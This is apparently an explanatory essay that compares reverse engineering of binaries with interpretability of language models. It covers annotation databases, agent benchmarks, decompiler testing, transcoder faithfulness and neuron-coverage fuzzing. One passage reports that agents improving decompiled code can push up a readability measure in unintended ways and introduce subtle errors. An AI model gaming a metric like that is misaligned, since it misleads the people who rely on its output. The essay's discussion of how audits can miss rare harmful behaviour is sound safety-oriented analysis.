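Analyzing a large binary can take months, so analysts need somewhere to keep the names and types they work out. IDA, Ghidra and Binary Ninja store these findings in a database, along with the results of automatic analysis, such as disassembled instructions, function boundaries and cross-references. Binary Ninja, for example, lets analysts add types, structures, comments, highlights and tags. Votipka and colleagues found that analysts prefer tools whose output they can relate closely to the code, and a note in the database appears beside the instructions it describes.

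### Three changes to one function

Suppose that the decompiler shows this function from the parking program, with names it has made up from addresses:

```c
int sub_1180(long a1) {
    if (*(int *)(a1 + 12) != 0)
        return 0;
    return 5 * sub_1140(*(int *)(a1 + 8));
}
```

The analyst has already read `sub_1140` and knows that it subtracts the three free hours.

1. The analyst renames `sub_1140` to `billable`. The database stores this name once, with the function's address, and the tool displays it at every call. The last line now reads `return 5 * billable(*(int *)(a1 + 8));`, so the number at offset 8 must be the hours.
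2. The analyst declares a structure called `stay`, with the number plate at offset 0, `hours` at offset 8 and an unknown `field_12`, and makes `a1` a pointer to it. The decompiler replaces the address arithmetic with `a1->hours` and `a1->field_12`.
3. The function charges 5 per billable hour, but nothing if `field_12` is set. The analyst guesses that this field marks drivers with a permit, renames it `permit` and calls the function `parking_fee`.

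```c
int parking_fee(struct stay *a1) {
    if (a1->permit != 0)
        return 0;
    return 5 * billable(a1->hours);
}
```

These changes also affect code that the analyst hasn't read yet. Here is part of another function before and after:

```c
if (sub_1200(*(long *)v3))         if (sub_1200(v3->plate))
    *(int *)(v3 + 12) = 1;             v3->permit = 1;
total += sub_1180(v3);             total += parking_fee(v3);
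```

The decompiler can infer the type of `v3` because the program passes it to `parking_fee`. The analyst can now guess that `sub_1200` looks up a number plate in a list of permit holders, without opening the function.

Mistakes spread in the same way. If the field really marks emergency vehicles, every function that uses it will display the wrong name, with no sign that the name is a guess.

### Sharing a database

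Sharing these databases was difficult at first. Eagle and Vidas (2008) complained that older versions of IDA could not open databases from version 5.2, so analysts with different versions had to talk face to face and copy changes by hand. Ida Sync, which Pedram Amini released in 2005, sent some changes to a central server. IDA now has a Teams add-on that, according to the reseller SoftwareOne, keeps a history of changes and helps analysts resolve conflicts. Ghidra Server does a similar job for Ghidra.

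These servers don't help a team that uses several decompilers. In Hex-Rays' *LLMs Have Reshaped How We Think About Decompilation and Collaboration*, a BinSync developer recalls that about 70% of his hacking team used IDA, 20% used Binary Ninja, and the rest used Ghidra or angr. BinSync therefore shares only function headers, stack variables, structures and comments, which all these tools have in common. It stores them in Git, a version-control system, and converts them to each tool's format. Experts can review beginners' changes and accept only the good ones.

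Lumina, a server run by IDA's maker Hex-Rays, lets analysts share function names even if they don't know each other. IDA sends it a checksum of a function's bytes, and if somebody has already annotated the same function in another binary, Lumina returns the name and type. Like FLIRT, it recognizes functions that have been identified before, but it isn't limited to catalogued libraries. The names are only as reliable as the analysts who supplied them.

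### What the database leaves out

A database records an analyst's conclusions but usually not the reasoning behind them. Henry and Peterson (2020), in *Exploring Provenance Needs in Software Reverse Engineering*, interviewed experienced reverse engineers and found that they struggled to manage hypotheses, organise results and report findings. They typically kept notes in separate files with no link to the code, and they rarely recorded dead ends. One estimated that eight out of ten hypotheses led nowhere, but had no good way to tell colleagues where not to look.

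These omissions slow teams down later. For *Investigating Collaboration in Software Reverse Engineering*, Wong (2022) interviewed eight experts from US Air Force units, most of whom mentioned Ghidra Server. A typical project occupied three to five engineers for about six months, during which some left and others joined. The newcomers could spend more time deciphering old notes and repeating analyses than making progress. Six of the eight experts used the issue tracker Jira to record who was working on what, but much of the problem-solving happened by looking over a colleague's shoulder, which left no record unless someone wrote one.

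*SensorRE* (Henry and Peterson, 2020) presents a tool that automatically records analysts' steps and displays them as a graph and a storyboard. In a user study, participants found the tool easy to use, and it improved their exploration of the program.

### Dashboards and supernodes

In interpretability, the closest equivalent to a database entry is a feature dashboard, a page that shows the passages that most activate a feature, the words the feature makes more or less likely, and usually a label. Neuronpedia, the public site whose labels Chen tested, began by asking volunteers to explain neurons. *Announcing Neuronpedia* says the site then switched to hosting dashboards for sparse autoencoders, at first only for GPT-2 Small. By June 2026, it also had a viewer for more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models. The site is open source, and Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* explains that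 researchers can run their own public or private copy with their own models and data.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, built an interface for exploring and changing the features of Llama 3 8B. The company has since deprecated its demo interface and API, according to a February 2026 note on its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. By contrast, an analyst's IDA database is a file on the analyst's own disk.

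Neuronpedia also offers a circuit tracer, which displays attribution graphs. Because several features often seem to have the same role, researchers group them by hand into supernodes to make a graph readable. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a graph might have two features for Texas that add 0.4 and 0.3 to a feature promoting "Austin". Grouped, they add 0.7. But if the researcher includes a third Texas feature that contributes −0.6, the total falls to 0.1, and the graph no longer shows that the third feature opposes the other two.

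A supernode resembles the structure `stay`, since both collect several items under one name. The evidence for grouping the structure's fields is stronger, because the program accesses them all through the same pointer. Researchers group features into a supernode mostly because their labels or activating passages look alike, which doesn't show that the network uses them together.

### Could labels spread through a network?

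A feature's label belongs to a numbered entry in a dictionary, much as a function's name belongs to an address, so software can easily show a new label in every graph that contains the feature. But relabeling a feature helps less than renaming `billable` did. A decompiler shows the exact expression around a name, which the analyst uses to work out the next one. An attribution graph shows how much one feature contributed to another on one prompt, which is rarely enough to work out what the second feature means.

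It isn't impossible to derive one label from others. Suppose that a feature reads from two earlier ones, "parking" and "night", whose values are always 0 or 1:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(0.6 \cdot \text{parking} + 0.5 \cdot \text{night} + b)$$

If the bias $b$ is −0.3, either input is enough to activate the feature. If it is −0.8, the feature activates only when both are present, and "overnight parking" would be a good label. A researcher can distinguish these cases from the weights alone.

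Real features usually take input from many others, some through attention, and their labels are only approximate. If the "parking" feature also responds to bridge tolls, then the label "overnight parking" is wrong for a toll paid at night, and a label derived from it may be even less accurate. Propagating types is safer because a type specifies how a program can use a value, and the decompiler can check this against every use it finds. Features have no established equivalent of types.

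Annotations are also hard to transfer after retraining. Analysts can use BinDiff to match the functions in a new version of a program to the old ones and copy the names across. But in Paulo and Belrose's tests, two dictionaries for the same model shared fewer than half of their features, so most labels from one would have no matching feature in the other.

Some of this loss is avoidable. Attention heads are part of the network itself, so notes about them remain valid when researchers train a new autoencoder, though not when they train a new model. Researchers could also save test prompts with each feature's label, including some that should not activate the feature. They could then run these prompts with a new autoencoder and look for a feature that activates only on the right ones.

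Dashboards have one advantage over binary databases because they show evidence beside the label. In IDA, the name `permit` looks the same whether the analyst proved it or guessed it. Neuronpedia also stores scores for many labels, though a high score alone is weak evidence. A dashboard doesn't normally show which other labels researchers considered and rejected. It is only partly like an annotation database, since it stores findings and some of the evidence for them, but each finding helps explain the next much less than in a binary database.

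### Agents that analyse binaries

Language models now do much of this work as agents, meaning they call tools, read the results and decide what to do next. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) cites plug-ins that connect agents to Ghidra, IDA Pro and Binary Ninja. The survey *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026) found that agents do their static analysis on decompiled code, most often from Ghidra or IDA Pro.

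BinSync's developer describes a qualifying round for the DEF CON hacking contest in which everyone on his team had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, operate IDA instead of opening a decompiler themselves. They suggested approaches and rejected results that didn't work. He reports that a single agent can fully reverse engineer most of the binaries on a system, but gives no figures.

In *CrackMeBench*, David and Gervais (2026) measured agents' success on small programs that accept only a certain password, file or serial number. Agents had five minutes and three attempts per program. Some tasks required a script that generates a valid serial number for any user name, and the researchers tested it on names the agent had never seen.

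| Model | Newly generated programs solved | Public programs solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 11 of 12 | 3 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 of 12 | 2 of 8 |
| Kimi K2 | 5 of 12 | 1 of 8 |

The generated programs had at most 54 lines of source code, so the scores are weak evidence about large binaries. Newer models have also come out since.

Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Reveree*, tested nine models on 88 challenges, and the models solved between 45% and 62% of them. They also tried telling four of the models to keep a ledger of established facts and open hypotheses, much like the records that Henry and Peterson's analysts lacked. On the harder set of challenges, the results were mixed:

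| Model | Solved without a ledger | Solved with a ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% | 55% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 28% | 31% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 34% |
| GPT-5.4 | 34% | 27% |

Each difference is two to four challenges, and the agents attempted each challenge only once, so all the differences could be due to chance. The software also didn't check whether the agents kept their ledgers properly.

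Poor records probably weren't the main reason runs failed. Agents recognised the central algorithm in 76% of successful runs on the harder set but in only 46% of failed ones. More money, more rounds or instructions not to give up fixed only 10% to 15% of the failures they were meant to address. But failed runs contained more repeated commands and more repeated analysis of the whole program, which a good list of dead ends might reduce.

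Neither benchmark tests the names and types that an agent would leave in a database, so an agent can do well on both and still leave misleading names behind. David and Gervais score only the answer. Benkraouda and colleagues also use a language model to judge, from the agent's reasoning and tool calls, which stages of the analysis it completed. *LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics* (2026) describes how agents trying to make decompiled code more readable can lose focus over many rounds, improve one measure of readability in unintended ways, and introduce subtle errors into what the code does.

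### Agents that analyse networks

Interpretability agents follow a similar loop. The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), built on Claude Opus 4.1, studies one component of a circuit at a time. In each round it examines the latest results, proposes three to five hypotheses and chooses the next experiments, which may include intervening on the network and inspecting attention patterns. At the end it writes a short description of the component and summarizes the main evidence, which is more than most analysts record in a database.

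*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that software can now find circuits fairly efficiently, but people still do most of the explaining. Its agents receive a circuit with examples of its inputs and outputs, give each component a role such as "indicator" or "aggregator", and describe what the whole circuit does. Other agents label single features, such as the one in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), which generates, refines and ranks hypotheses about features of Gemma-2-2B.

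Success is harder to define for these agents because no program accepts or rejects their answers. *SAGE* (2025), which compares its agents' labels with Neuronpedia's, comes closest to such a test. It checks whether new text written from a label activates the feature, much as David and Gervais tested scripts on new user names. A label that is too narrow, such as "parking fees" for a feature that responds to all small charges, can pass this test, so *SAGE* also measures how well the label predicts the feature's activations on other text.

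Researchers can compare an agent's explanation with a published one, but the agent may have memorized the published version. Benkraouda and colleagues found this problem with binaries. Claude Opus 4.7 reproduced the exact secret answers to two of the 27 easier challenges when given only the challenge descriptions. Similarly, an agent that correctly explains GPT-2 Small's well-known name circuit might have learned the explanation from its training data.

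## How can a reconstruction be checked against the original?

A wrong name in an analyst's database can go unnoticed for years, because nobody can run a name. Decompiled code is itself a program, so a developer can compile it again, run it beside the original and see whether the two behave alike. Suppose that a decompiler turns `billable` into this:

```c
int sub_1140(unsigned int a1) {
    if (a1 > 3)
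        return a1 - 3;
    return 0;
}
```

The decompiled code gives the right answer for any real parking time, but for an input of −1 it returns −4 where the original returns 0, because −1 becomes 4,294,967,295 in an unsigned variable. One such mismatch proves the decompilation wrong, even if a million other inputs match. Testing methods differ mainly in how they search for such an input.

### Running both versions

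In *DecompileBench*, Gao, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested twelve decompilers on 23,400 functions from 130 open-source projects. They compiled each function separately, decompiled it and tried to recompile the result. If that worked, they put the new function into the original program and ran the program on a stored set of inputs. A function passed if every condition in the program came out true and false exactly as many times as with the original function.

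| Decompiler | Output compiles | Output passes |
|---|---|---|
| Hex-Rays | 58.3% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4o, revising Hex-Rays output | 55.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, revising Hex-Rays output | 58.2% | 25.4% |
| Ghidra | 41.3% | 27.8% |
| MLM, a model trained for decompilation | 31.9% | 20.0% |
| angr | 22.1% | 14.0% |

These are averages over five optimisation settings. The pass rate for Hex-Rays fell from 52.3% on unoptimised code to 36.1% on highly optimised code.

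The test can miss errors. If the decompiled `billable` subtracted 2 instead of 3, the condition inside it would still evaluate the same way, and the function would fail the test only if a later condition depended on the result. The test also fails functions whose logic is right but which don't compile. *Decaf* (Shypula, Bastani and Schwartz, 2026) introduces an exporter for Ghidra that declares the functions, types and global variables the decompiled code refers to. On a different set of functions, which were stripped and optimised, the exporter raised the share that behaved correctly from 34.2% to 80.3%. Many of Ghidra's apparent failures were therefore caused by missing declarations, which a human reader would hardly notice.

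### Mutants and solvers

A tester can also create new programs whose correct results are already known. If `billable` runs only on an input of 5, the line `return 0` never executes, so the tester can change it to `return 7` and the function must still return 2. *How far we have come* (Liu and Wang, 2020) tested C decompilers with such variants by comparing the original's results with those of the recompiled output on the same inputs. The method needs source code, which Liu and Wang took from a generator of random programs. It also didn't support C structures, so it couldn't reveal errors in how a decompiler recovered them.

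Zou, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *D-Helix*, avoid both the source code and the choice of inputs. Their tool executes each function symbolically, which means that it uses an unknown $h$ in place of a number and records how the result depends on it. For the original `billable` and the faulty version above, the formulas are

$$f(h) = \begin{cases} h-3 & \text{if } h > 3 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad g(h) = \begin{cases} h-3 & \text{if } h > 3 \text{ or } h < 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

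The tool then uses a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying given conditions, to look for an $h$ with $f(h) \neq g(h)$. Here the solver could return −1. If it proves that no such value exists, the two formulas agree on every input.

Zou and colleagues applied the tool to about 93,000 functions decompiled by Ghidra and angr. It flagged 4,515 as wrong and led them to 25 distinct bugs, 17 of them previously unknown. In one case, the source compared a character with 128, while Ghidra's output compared it with −128. One of Ghidra's simplification rules changed the comparison, and another then shortened the constant to a single byte, in which 128 and −128 have the same bits. Switching off either rule fixed the error.

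The tool flagged only about 1.2% of the Ghidra functions it could analyse. This is far below the failure rate in Gao and colleagues' test, partly because the tool first repairs compilation errors and sets aside the functions it can't repair. It also compares only return values, may stop following a loop early, and replaces each call to outside code with a simple formula, so a verdict of "equivalent" doesn't prove that the reconstruction matches the real function.

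According to Abusabha and Hwang, the research decompiler FoxDec checks its recovered control flow with a proof assistant, software that verifies every step of a mathematical proof. But it works only on restricted binaries, for example those without indirect jumps or global variables. In Burk and colleagues' competition, players knew their reconstruction was correct when it compiled to exactly the original instructions. A mismatch doesn't mean the code is wrong, though, because correct code can compile to different instructions.

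### Readable code and correct code

Neural decompilers often produce code that is easier to read than Ghidra's but wrong. Shypula and colleagues give the example of a function that splits a number into two factors. For 10, it tries 3 × 3 and 4 × 2, neither of which equals 10, and then returns 5 and 2. LLM4Decompile, a language model trained for decompilation, produced a tidy version that omits the check on the product. Like the original, this version returns 4 and 3 for 12, but it returns 3 and 3 for 10. Ghidra's version was correct but harder to read, with variables called `iVar1` and `iVar2` and a `goto`.

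Comparing the output with the source text would barely lower its score for the missing check, yet Shimane and colleagues found that 89 of 116 machine-learning studies on decompilation relied on matching the output against reference answers. Tests that run the code were much rarer. Gao and colleagues measured both clarity and behaviour. They had a language model compare pairs of outputs for clarity and converted the wins into Elo ratings, as in chess. MLM scored 1,581 and Hex-Rays 1,162, but MLM's output passed the behavioural test less than half as often as Hex-Rays's.

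Kohli and colleagues found the same trade-off in their October 2026 evaluation. Their 45,000 samples came from compiling 500 functions for nine types of processor at five optimisation levels, with and without symbols. They measured readability gain as the improvement over an ordinary decompiler's output on an index of 31 features.

| Method | Functions that behave correctly | Readability gain |
|---|---|---|
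| Agent4Decompile | 58% | 0.05 |
| FidelityGPT | 35% | 0.42 |
| SK2Decompile | 33% | 0.33 |
| DeGPT | 25% | 0.31 |

Agent4Decompile sends compiler errors and failed tests back to the model, which then repairs its code. To isolate part of this effect, Kohli and colleagues gave a model one round of compiler messages on 50 functions. The number of correct results rose by 25.5%, but the readability gain shrank by 18.3% because the model added defensive code to make the function compile. Recovered code can also compile and still be impossible to test. When models recovered C++ and Rust programs in their original language, 80% to 88% of the results compiled but had the wrong arguments or return type, so the test program couldn't call them.

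*Decaf* selects among candidates instead of repairing one. Its model writes 32 versions of a function, and the system compiles each and compares the machine code with the original. If one matches exactly, the system chooses it. Otherwise, a second model estimates which version is most likely to be equivalent. The researchers ran code to prepare this second model's training data and to measure how often the chosen version was correct, but the system doesn't run any of the versions when choosing between them.

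On stripped, optimised functions, selection raised the share of correct results from 59.1% to 83.9%, and the chosen code was slightly closer to the source. For 70.9% of the functions, at least one version compiled to exactly the original bytes, although this assumes the analyst knows the developer's compiler and settings. The same selection raised LLM4Decompile's share of correct results from 24.0% to 73.5% without further training. Readability and correctness therefore conflict less when a system can generate many versions and check each one.

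### Replacing part of a network

In interpretability, the closest equivalent of decompiled code is a replacement model, a more readable model that researchers substitute for part of a network. Its usual building block is the transcoder, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda used in 2024 to trace circuits through MLPs. A transcoder has the same encoder-decoder architecture as a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the MLP's output for an input $x$ instead of reconstructing $x$. If $\hat{y}$ is the prediction, training minimises $\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \hat{y} \rVert^2$ plus the usual sparsity penalty. Each feature reads from one direction and writes to another, so researchers can follow a computation through the MLP a few features at a time.

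If several layers strengthen the same feature one after another, ordinary transcoders represent it again in every layer. Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders avoid this by letting a feature write to its own layer and all later ones. With $z_k$ for the strengths of the features in layer $k$, the predicted output of the MLP in layer $\ell$ is a sum over all layers up to that point:

$$\hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\,k \to \ell}\, z_k$$

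A transcoder's predictions of an MLP's output are never exact. Suppose the MLP outputs (2.0, 1.0) and the transcoder predicts (1.7, 1.1). The difference, (0.3, −0.1), becomes an error node. Researchers add it back and fix the attention patterns and normalisation at their original values, which gives them a model that reproduces the network exactly on that prompt. Attribution graphs trace connections through this corrected model.

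Perfect agreement on one prompt is no evidence for the explanation, because the error nodes would correct even a useless transcoder. Similarly, where the Hex-Rays decompiler can't translate an instruction, it inserts the assembly code unchanged. But the assembly code still computes the right result on other inputs, whereas an error node is a list of numbers from a single run, so researchers have to run the original network again to get the errors for a different prompt.

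### Measuring faithfulness

To test the explanation itself, researchers leave out the error nodes. The most common measure is the share of the loss recovered. With $L$ for the loss on new text,

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{replacement}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Researchers can disable a component of the original model, put the replacement in its place, and measure how much of the lost performance returns. The score is 0 if none returns and 1 if all of it does. They can also count how often the original model and the model with the replacement predict the same next token, or calculate the KL divergence between their predictions. To test whether the replacement responds to changes as the original does, they can change a feature in both models and compare the effects on later layers.

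Anthropic's researchers reported results of all these kinds in 2025. When they replaced every MLP of an 18-layer language model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's about half the time. For the perturbation test, they used the corrected model for each prompt. One layer after a change, its activations had shifted in much the same direction as the original's, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew over further layers.

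More recent methods also leave a gap. Keeping only the important pieces of Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition raised the loss by 0.23 to 0.31, which means the model gave the correct next token about 21% to 27% less probability on average (geometric mean). In 2024, OpenAI researchers had expressed such a gap in terms of training compute. When they inserted a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features into GPT-4, the loss matched what one would expect from a model trained with about a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

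### Why a good score can mislead

The share of loss recovered depends on how the researcher disables the original component for comparison. Suppose the model's loss is 3.0 with the original component and 3.3 with the reconstruction. If setting the component's output to zero raises the loss to 13, the reconstruction recovers 97%. If setting the output to its average raises the loss only to 5, the same reconstruction recovers 85%.

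Miller, Chughtai and Saunders showed in 2024 that circuit scores have this problem too. They rescored published circuits, including the name circuit in GPT-2 Small, and the scores changed a lot when they ablated connections instead of whole components or used different replacement values. These choices also affected which circuit scored best on a task. In 2026, Geng and colleagues found that the score selected the wrong circuit far more often when they replaced activations with zeros than when they used activations from other prompts, which suggests that the problem remains. A benchmark such as *MIB* makes scores comparable by fixing one procedure, but that procedure isn't necessarily right for every purpose.

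Averaging can hide errors. Suppose the full model gives the right name a 2-point lead over the wrong one on each of two prompts, while a circuit gives it a 4-point lead on the first and no lead on the second. The average lead is 2 points in both cases, so the circuit scores 100% even though it is off by 2 points on every prompt. Measures that compare the models prompt by prompt avoid this, but they still cover only the prompts in the sample. A transcoder that does well on web text may do badly on unusual prompts written to provoke dangerous behaviour, which could be the ones an auditor cares about.

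A replacement can also produce the right outputs by the wrong mechanism. A 2025 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread constructed an example with a layer that computes absolute values, using one unit for positive numbers and one for negative numbers. When one particular input occurred very often in the training data, the transcoder learned a feature that detected this input and produced the whole answer. Training favoured this shortcut because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for several. The note proposes training the transcoder to match both the layer's output and how that output changes when the input changes slightly.

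Decompiled code can often use a different mechanism from the original without harm. For example, a decompiler may write `x / 3` where the original used a multiplication and a shift, but the results agree for every possible `x`. Nobody can establish such agreement between a large network and a replacement model. Researchers have to generalise from the prompts they tried, which is safe only if the replacement works in the same way as the original.

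### Testing the explanation itself

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced causal scrubbing in 2022 to test a hypothesis about what each part of a network does. The hypothesis implies that certain activations are interchangeable. Researchers swap these at random throughout the network, replace everything that should be irrelevant if the hypothesis is true, and measure how much of the original performance remains.

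One hypothesis is that the rest of a network uses the parking neuron's output only to determine whether the driver has to pay. Inputs of five and nine hours should then be interchangeable, because the driver has to pay in both cases. If the next layer only determines whether to print a receipt, swapping the neuron's outputs of 2 and 6 changes nothing, which is consistent with the hypothesis. If the next layer calculates the bill, the swap produces a wrong amount, which refutes the hypothesis.

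Redwood's researchers applied the method to small transformers. The usual simple account of induction heads preserved well under half of the heads' contribution, and the researchers had to refine it to preserve most of that contribution. However, a vague hypothesis passes more easily than a precise one because it permits fewer swaps, and one that permits none always gets a perfect score. Errors in different places can also cancel out in the average.

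Compact proofs provide a guarantee. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a transformer with one attention head and no MLP that reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. One can measure its accuracy by trying all $64^4 = 16{,}777{,}216$ inputs, but an explanation of how the model works allows a much shorter calculation. If the head attends mainly to the largest number and copies it to the output, one can use the weights to calculate the least attention the largest number can receive and the weakest effect copying it can have. If the correct answer still scores highest in this worst case, it scores highest for every input the case covers.

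The proof gives a lower limit on the network's accuracy. This limit is often below the true accuracy because the calculation combines worst cases that may never occur together. A proof based on a false explanation is still valid, since it refers to the actual weights, but its limit will usually be weak. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks and found that shorter proofs gave weaker limits. Small, apparently random irregularities in the weights were a major obstacle, because the proof has to allow for all of them adding up in the worst way.

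Wu, Jaburi and colleagues extended the approach the same year to tiny networks that combine permutations. Their explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, while earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee. Nothing comparable seems to exist even for a language model as small as GPT-2 Small.

### How close is close enough?

Two functions are equivalent only if they return the same result for every input, so the unsigned version of `billable` is wrong because of −1, however rarely that input occurs. A decompiler benchmark reports the percentage of functions that passed, whereas a faithfulness score measures how far a single explanation is from the network. Current replacement models differ at least slightly from the original on nearly every prompt, so finding another difference does not refute an explanation, and researchers have not agreed on a threshold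 for accepting or rejecting one. Replacement models are therefore only partial analogues of decompiled code, and faithfulness measures are partial analogues of equivalence tests.

An approximate explanation may still be good enough for many purposes. Analysts use Hex-Rays every day, although more than half of the functions it decompiled failed Gao and colleagues' test. They also know its limits. Zou and colleagues cite a study in which 11 of 16 reverse engineers gave less weight to decompiled code because they considered it error-prone. An analyst can use the output to find the interesting part of a program and then read the machine instructions there. Similarly, a researcher can use a replacement model to form a hypothesis and then test it by intervening on the original network. With that check, an error in the replacement model will mostly waste the researcher's time.

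This reply is convincing when researchers want to find something, but much less so when they want to rule something out. Suppose that a harmful behaviour affects one token in 100,000, and that the replacement model misses it, raising the loss on those tokens by 10. The average loss rises by only 0.0001, far less than the gap of at least 0.23 in Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition. An auditor who relied on the average would not notice that the behaviour was missing.

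## Do fuzzing and coverage criteria work for neural networks?

Average scores can hide rare failures, so testers also search for the inputs that cause them. Binary analysts often do this with a fuzzer, a tool that runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and saves those that crash it.

### The fuzzing loop

A coverage-guided fuzzer starts with a queue of sample inputs, called seeds, and repeats four steps:

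1. Take an input from the queue and mutate it, for instance by changing a byte.
2. Run the program on the new input and record which branches it takes.
3. If the program crashes, save the input for the analyst.
4. If the run reached a branch that no earlier input had reached, add the new input to the queue. Otherwise, discard it.

A bug can't cause a crash if its code never runs, so, as *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) explains, tests that execute more of a program's statements are more likely to find its faults. Coverage also lets a fuzzer progress in small steps. Suppose a parking machine checks messages one byte at a time and crashes on the three-byte message `PAY`. A random three-byte message has a 1 in 16,777,216 chance of matching it. A fuzzer that replaces one random byte per run has a 1 in 768 chance of getting the `P`. It keeps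 that input because the program went on to check the second byte, and it can find the other two letters the same way. If it always mutates its latest find, it needs about 2,304 runs on average. Coverage would not help if the machine compared all three bytes at once.

A tester also needs an oracle, a way to tell whether a result is wrong. Fuzzers mostly rely on crashes, because a crash is a fault whatever the program is for. Sanitizers add checks that stop the program as soon as it makes certain errors that might otherwise go unnoticed, such as reading past the end of a buffer. Since many inputs can trigger the same bug, testers group crashes by their stack traces. *Bootstrapping Fuzzers for Compilers of Low-Resource Language Dialects Using Language Models* (2025) compares fuzzers by how many distinct crashes they find and how many lines of code they reach in five 24-hour trials.

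### Counting neurons instead of branches

Branch coverage is useless for an ordinary transformer, which runs all its operations on the first prompt. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage as a replacement. It is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold $t$ on at least one input $x$ in the test set $T$:

$$\text{NC}(T,t) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \text{out}(n,x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

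Here $N$ is the set of all neurons, and the outputs in each layer are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Take a network with four neurons and a test set of three inputs:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Input 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Input 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Highest value | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the inputs cover neurons 1 and 2, so the coverage is 50%. With a threshold of 0.25 it is 75%, and with a threshold of 0 it is 100%. Branch coverage needs no threshold, because a program either takes a branch or doesn't.

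DeepXplore uses gradients to alter an input until several similar networks give different outputs for it, while also activating as many previously inactive neurons as possible. The resulting inputs had 34.4% higher neuron coverage than random ones, as expected from a method that maximises coverage. More usefully, retraining the networks on these inputs improved their accuracy by up to 3%.

DeepGauge, published by Ma and colleagues in 2018, added finer criteria. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines them. Suppose a neuron's output stayed between 0 and 10 during training. K-multisection coverage divides this range into $k$ equal sections and measures the share that the tests reach. With five sections, outputs of 1, 1.5 and 7 reach two of them, or 40%. Neuron boundary coverage counts outputs outside the range on either side, while strong neuron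 activation coverage counts only those above it. Top-$k$ coverage is the share of neurons that are among the $k$ most active in their layer on at least one input. Ma and colleagues found that adding adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to cause a wrong answer, tended to raise most of these measures.

*TensorFuzz* (2018) applied the whole fuzzing loop to neural networks. It keeps an input if the network's activations on that input are far enough from those on all earlier inputs. It can be used to search for numerical errors, which are the closest equivalent to a crash in a network, and for inputs on which a network and a lower-precision copy disagree.

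### Does higher coverage mean better tests?

Li and colleagues soon questioned this evidence in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019). They found adversarial examples throughout the finely divided space that the criteria define, but very few natural inputs. A tool that searches for adversarial examples will therefore find them whether or not it uses coverage to guide the search. Li and colleagues concluded that the search itself, rather than high coverage, probably explained why earlier work had found faults.

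Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested the idea on a larger scale. They took two standard methods for generating adversarial examples and added a term that rewards even activity across each layer, which raises neuron coverage. With different settings, they generated 2,095 test suites containing over 200,000 images for eight networks that classified images or steered cars. They then calculated how coverage correlated with three properties of a good test suite:

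- Defect detection is how often the altered images cause a wrong answer.
- Naturalness is how realistic the images are according to two automatic measures.
- Output impartiality is how evenly the network's answers are spread over the possible classes. It is 1 if all classes are equally common. With two classes and a 90/10 split, it is 0.47.

| Property | Results with a strong positive correlation | Results with a negative correlation |
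|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Output impartiality | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the goal of test generation, though they don't conclude that it is useless. Their added term pushes all neurons towards the same level of activity, which may itself produce strange images. The results therefore apply less to a tester who raises coverage by collecting more varied photographs.

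Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, retrained networks on inputs from DeepHunter, a coverage-guided fuzzer. Higher coverage did not bring a matching improvement in the networks' quality, and DeepHunter was less effective than an attack that follows the gradient. Such an attack can use the gradient to work out how to change every pixel to make a wrong answer more likely, while new coverage only indicates that something unfamiliar has happened. Ordinary programs have no gradient to follow, which is why a fuzzer needs coverage for the `PAY` message.

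### A branch has its own code

When a test takes a branch for the first time, the processor executes instructions that no earlier test could have checked. For a neural network, a tester might choose to count a neuron as covered when its output exceeds 0.5. A test that raises the output from 0.4 to 0.6 then increases coverage, but it uses the same weights as earlier tests and executes no new instructions.

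A neuron can also take part in several unrelated computations. If one neuron responds to both parking fees and bridge tolls, a prompt about parking covers the neuron without testing its response to tolls. A computation may also depend on a particular combination of neurons. Four neurons that are each on or off have 16 combinations, but a single input that activates all four achieves 100% neuron coverage. The 3,072 neurons in one MLP of GPT-2 Small have more than $10^{924}$ combinations, too many to test. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports finding further corner cases after neuron coverage had reached 100%.

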